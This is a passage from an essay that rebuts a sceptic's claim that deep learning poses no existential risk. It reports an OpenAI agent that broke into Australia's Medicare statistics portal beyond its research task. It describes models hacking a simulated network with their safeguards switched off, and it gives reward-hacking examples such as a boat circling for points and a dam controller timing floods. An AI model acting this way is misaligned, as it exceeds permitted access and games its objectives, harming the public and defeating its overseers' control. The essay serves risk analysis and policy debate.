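The evidence Maclure himself gave was that language models confabulate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59 percent answers about 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly and declines 16, while the one with a rate of 4 percent answers about two wrongly and declines 38. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, and a model that declined every question would get the best possible score, zero.

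Those two rates are real figures from Artificial Analysis. In November 2026, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." gave 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

All four are deep-learning systems, so such a wide spread in their rates does not fit the idea that deep learning itself makes a model guess instead of declining to answer. How a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty seems to matter far more. The measure does not penalise a model for declining questions it could have answered, so some of the low rates may reflect excessive caution, though that would also be the developer's choice.

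Astra's results also contradict the link Maclure drew between confabulation and poor generalisation. Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but had the highest guessing rate of the four. Confabulation is a serious fault in a product people rely on for facts, but it is a bad indicator of whether a model can cope with new problems.

### Performance and understanding

None of this will persuade someone who doesn't think performance settles the question. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51 percent of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49 percent disagreed.

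That split involves two different doubts. One is about competence, and Mitchell and Krakauer give an example. An early language model called BERT came close to human scores on a test of arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose between the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the test to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing, which confirmed the sceptics' suspicion about what it could do.

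Doubts of this sort are still reasonable. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compared language models of up to 70 billion weights with leading programs built to work out what pronouns refer to. The specialised programs did relatively badly on Winograd schemas but better than the language models on certain pronouns from naturally occurring text, so a good score on the schemas did not guarantee skill with pronouns in ordinary text.

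The other doubt is whether LLMs understand what words mean. An LLM can use the word "tickle", but it has never felt a tickle, however well it does on exams. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, puts this doubt in its most general form by arguing that computation cannot understand anything. Bishop relies first on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones he receives. The rules are so good that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same rules has nothing more that would let it understand.

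Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, and some reply that the whole system understands even if Searle does not. Even if Searle is right, his example stipulates that the answers are perfect, so it gives no reason to expect a machine's answers to be bad. Bishop nevertheless concludes that without genuine understanding, machines will not transfer knowledge smoothly between domains and AGI will remain as far away as ever. Examples from real assistants, such as Siri's response to a request to put a litre of books on a shopping list, might support this conclusion, but they showed what the assistants of the time could do, and newer systems can make them out of date.

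Bishop's second argument, which comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, does set a limit on performance. It concerns a program assumed to contain every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation will never stop. The mathematicians are also assumed to know that the program makes no mistakes. The program halts only when it has shown that the computation it is given runs forever. If it is given a computation that amounts to examining itself, it cannot halt, because it would then have shown that it never halts. So it runs forever without showing that it does. Mathematicians who follow this reasoning know that it runs forever, so the program does not contain all their methods.

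The argument's weak point is its assumption that mathematicians could know the program is free of mistakes. If human reasoning follows a procedure too complicated for anyone to verify, the argument fails. Even if it succeeds, the limit concerns a peculiar self-referential case and gives no reason to think that a machine would fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bishop's third argument is about sensation and has no bearing on performance.

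*Deflating Deflationism* takes a middle position. It defends crediting LLMs with knowledge and beliefs when doing so assumes little about an inner life, but argues for more caution about crediting them with consciousness.

Maclure wanted to draw a conclusion about where deep learning was heading. Of the two claims about understanding, only the claim that deep learning lacks competence could support such a conclusion, and the record since GPT-3 is strong evidence against that claim. Deep learning may well lack a grasp of meaning, but that doesn't let us predict what machines will be unable to do.

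### Deep learning with additions

Maclure's best defence is that deep learning did not do all this by itself, so the sceptics were right that something was missing, and engineers supplied it. Today's systems also learn by reinforcement, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They use tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and in mathematics a proof checker catches their errors. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, had made a similar point in Nautilus. His article *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* described deep learning as one element in an ensemble that also includes statistical inference and deductive logic.

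There is some truth in this. A language model without a checker can produce a long, plausible proof with a gap in it, and 17 million lines would be very hard to trust without one. But Lean only accepts or rejects steps that something else has to propose. Reinforcement learning was not new either. It had helped train AlphaGo in 2016, so it was already part of the boom Maclure was writing about, and it adjusts a neural network's weights just as other training does.

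The defence also requires Maclure to give up his forecast. If developers could make up for the weaknesses of deep learning with methods that were mostly available in 2019, then deep learning's successes did bring general systems closer, and people who took them as a sign of further progress were right to do so.

A narrower doubt remains about work that nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show, as in choosing a new direction for research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.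 Judging what is worth doing is a large part of what people call good sense, and models still show the gap there that Maclure described in 2019. That gap may also close, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

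## Whether the danger depends on understanding or general intelligence

Maclure's second step is to argue that because deep learning will not produce AGI, it poses no existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This assumes that a machine could endanger humanity only if it were generally intelligent. If that is false, people could have good reason to fear deep learning even if Maclure is right about everything it lacks.

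### What a dangerous system would need

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out the case for worry by answering four questions. As Bostrom argued, AI systems might seek power because resources and survival help with almost any goal. They might get it through great skill, through numbers (software is easy to copy), or because people hand it over, as an army might by letting AI control its drones. Catastrophe could follow if they competed with humans for resources. Companies might release such systems anyway, because of competition or because the systems looked safe until they were in use.

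None of these answers mentions a grasp of meaning. Bales and colleagues add that the argument depends on skill at the various tasks that help to gain power, and does not require consciousness, humanlike beliefs and desires, or even a single general intelligence. They therefore suggest "supercapability" as a better word than "superintelligence".

Skill can go wrong without understanding. In one small case, researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, but the system steered the boat in circles and collected points indefinitely.

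The same fault could kill people if the system controlled a dam. Suppose a power company trains a program to decide when to release water. The reward is the day's income, minus a penalty of €50,000 whenever an hourly gauge reading at a town downstream is above flood level. Steady releases earn €10,000 a day. One large burst when prices peak would raise that to €14,000, but it would flood the riverbank at the town for 40 minutes. If the program ignores the gauge when it times the burst, a reading falls within the flood two times out of three. The average reward is then 14,000 − 2/3 × 50,000, or about −€19,000. But if the water arrives just after one reading, it has gone before the next, and the reward is the full €14,000.

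A program trained by reinforcement will probably find this timing if it tries enough of them. People walking by the river then drown because the program is good at its task, even if it has no idea what a town is or that anyone walks there.

Maclure could fairly answer that a flood is not an existential risk, and that the company would switch the program off after the first one. To threaten humanity, a system would have to deal with people who were trying to stop it. That takes many skills a dam controller lacks, such as predicting what its operators will do and finding money or computers elsewhere. So Maclure is right that breadth matters. But the breadth required is in competence, and it can have large gaps. A system could be hopeless at charades and at comforting a child and still be good enough at hacking, persuasion and planning to be very hard to stop.

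Müller and Cannon, two philosophers whom Bales and colleagues discuss, better defend the link between danger and general intelligence. They argue that AI would threaten humanity only if it could reflect on its own goals and change them, but that a system able to do this would seek ethical coherence instead of keeping whatever goal it started with. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

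Poor generalisation, which Maclure treats as reassuring, can itself be dangerous. In another experiment, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them skilfully in places without monsters, where they served no purpose. A system that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal is harder to contain than one that simply breaks down on unfamiliar cases.

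The case for worry also depends on the uncertain premise that advanced AI will have goals of its own. The researcher Eric Drexler thinks it is both possible and desirable to build advanced systems without such goals. Others object that the relevant goals are those that training produces, which may be far from arbitrary. Bales and colleagues themselves advise readers to treat the argument as a case for plausibility rather than a proof.

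### Hacking in a test and in Australia

Hacking would be an obvious way for an AI system to acquire resources. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published its results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help, although the designers had planted no way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

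The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so the result does not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real team might well have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. The institute nevertheless regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

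In June 2026, an OpenAI agent used such skills against a real government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

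The task did not require a break-in, but the agent treated access as a means to finish the job. This fits Bostrom's prediction about intermediate goals, though one incident is weak evidence of a general tendency. The breach also looks like a failure of common sense. A junior researcher writing a report would know not to hack the government to get the figures. The agent may have lacked this knowledge, or its training may not have made it use what it knew. Either way, a gap in good sense of the kind Maclure describes made this system more dangerous because it was otherwise so capable.

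Neither case shows an existential risk, since one was a simulation and the other did little direct damage. But in both, the models had an ability that could do serious harm, and they gained it without anyone first having to settle whether they understood anything or counted as AGI.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Sceptics have stronger arguments that do not depend on AI lacking understanding. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that the intelligence explosion Good predicted would follow. Thorstad argues that an explosion requires extraordinary growth, and that its defenders have not produced the extraordinary evidence needed to support that claim.

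Predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on large assumptions about how AI would improve. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence while difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If each doubling takes nine months, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, takes seven and a half years. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that difficulty halves each time intelligence doubles. The second doubling then takes four and a half months, the third a little over two, and infinitely many doublings take 18 months in total.

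Bostrom supports the extra assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Thorstad replies that this history is evidence against the assumption. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry sustained the doubling only by spending far more on research. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch are caught first. Intelligence also doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

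Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Fast growth also often stops. Under a famous 1960 model, past trends implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

This is a better argument than Maclure's because a new model that passes another test of common sense does nothing to refute it. But it still allows for considerable danger. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which assesses philosophers' criticisms of the idea, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could still change models' capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck allows for this, since a tenfold speed-up would be small for an intelligence explosion but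 would still fit ten years of progress into one.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar result mathematically. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. That is hard to imagine while each round includes training a large model and checking the result. But the argument does not rule out growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity.

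METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its staff. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

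These numbers are uncertain. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times with models from all developers included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

A doubled rate is far short of an explosion, and Thorstad would be right to say that one fast stretch does not show that the pace will last. But it does make diminishing returns a weaker reason not to worry about the next few years. Chipmakers made up for an eighteenfold fall in productivity by putting more resources into research, and a company can add researchers by copying an AI that does research. People remain a bottleneck for now. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing.

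Catastrophe is also harder to argue for without an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith bases a case for existential risk on more ordinary abilities, including hacking, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad answers that slower growth gives rivals and governments time to react, and that nobody has shown in enough detail how such abilities could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He reports an increasingly common view that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short. The Zero Energy result strengthens the case for one of the abilities Carlsmith lists, but it doesn't supply the detail Thorstad finds missing. Thorstad also argues that distant threats are less urgent, which looks weaker given the pace METR found.

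In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a different kind of deflation. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades, with existing institutions able to keep humans in control. They distinguish the invention of methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through society, each of which happens at its own speed. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, LLMs are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who use one to make simple apps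 are early adopters. Where mistakes have grave consequences, adoption lags technical ability by decades, because organisations and regulators change slowly. An AI system's good exam results are therefore weak evidence of its economic impact.

Unlike Maclure's argument, this one could still hold even if a model matched humans on every test. But the Australian breach shows a gap in it. Slow adoption limits the harm AI can do in the jobs people give it, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had never adopted the agent that broke into its portal. Adoption has also been fast at AI companies, which began using their own models for research almost at once. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is a normal technology, though its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

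In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Science may stall before AI becomes dangerous, or humanity may ban the research. If powerful systems are built anyway, their goals may lead them to spare us, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals don't. Maclure relies on the first possibility, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on human control. Any one of the four is enough, so a flaw in Maclure's argument does not mean that catastrophe is coming. If science stalls by itself, people need to do very little, whereas reliable oversight takes years of preparation. Cappelen and colleagues also think AI of roughly human level could threaten humanity, so science would have to stall fairly early.

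### Present harms and extreme risks

Maclure wants a great deal of work on the harms of existing AI. Some people with the same priorities think that fear of superintelligence hinders this work. Thorstad cites a panel of AI researchers who lamented the focus on radical long-term outcomes, and suggests concentrating on better-evidenced problems such as bias, transparency and distorted labour markets. Thorstad also argues that belief in an intelligence explosion helped to move charitable money from global health and development to preventing an AI catastrophe. Those causes do compete for donations, but this example doesn't show that work on biased algorithms lost any money.

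Lawmakers have less need to choose between present harms and the risks of superintelligence, since a parliament can deal with both. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

Some rules would also serve both concerns. A duty to monitor agents and report breaches promptly, for example, would protect people's data, which concerns Maclure, and give early warning of agents that their developers could not control. The Medicare breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach nine days after the email was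 sent. Albanese criticised the company's response, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Information Age reports that the incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Other rules would help with only one of the two. Auditing hiring software for discrimination can protect job applicants from unfair rejection, but it does nothing about AI that accelerates AI research. A cap on automated research would limit that acceleration without helping the applicants. Maclure's forecast matters most for measures like the cap, which impose burdens now and bring benefits only if dangerous systems are possible. A government that trusted the forecast would have little reason to accept those burdens, and would have less time to prepare if the forecast turned out to be wrong.
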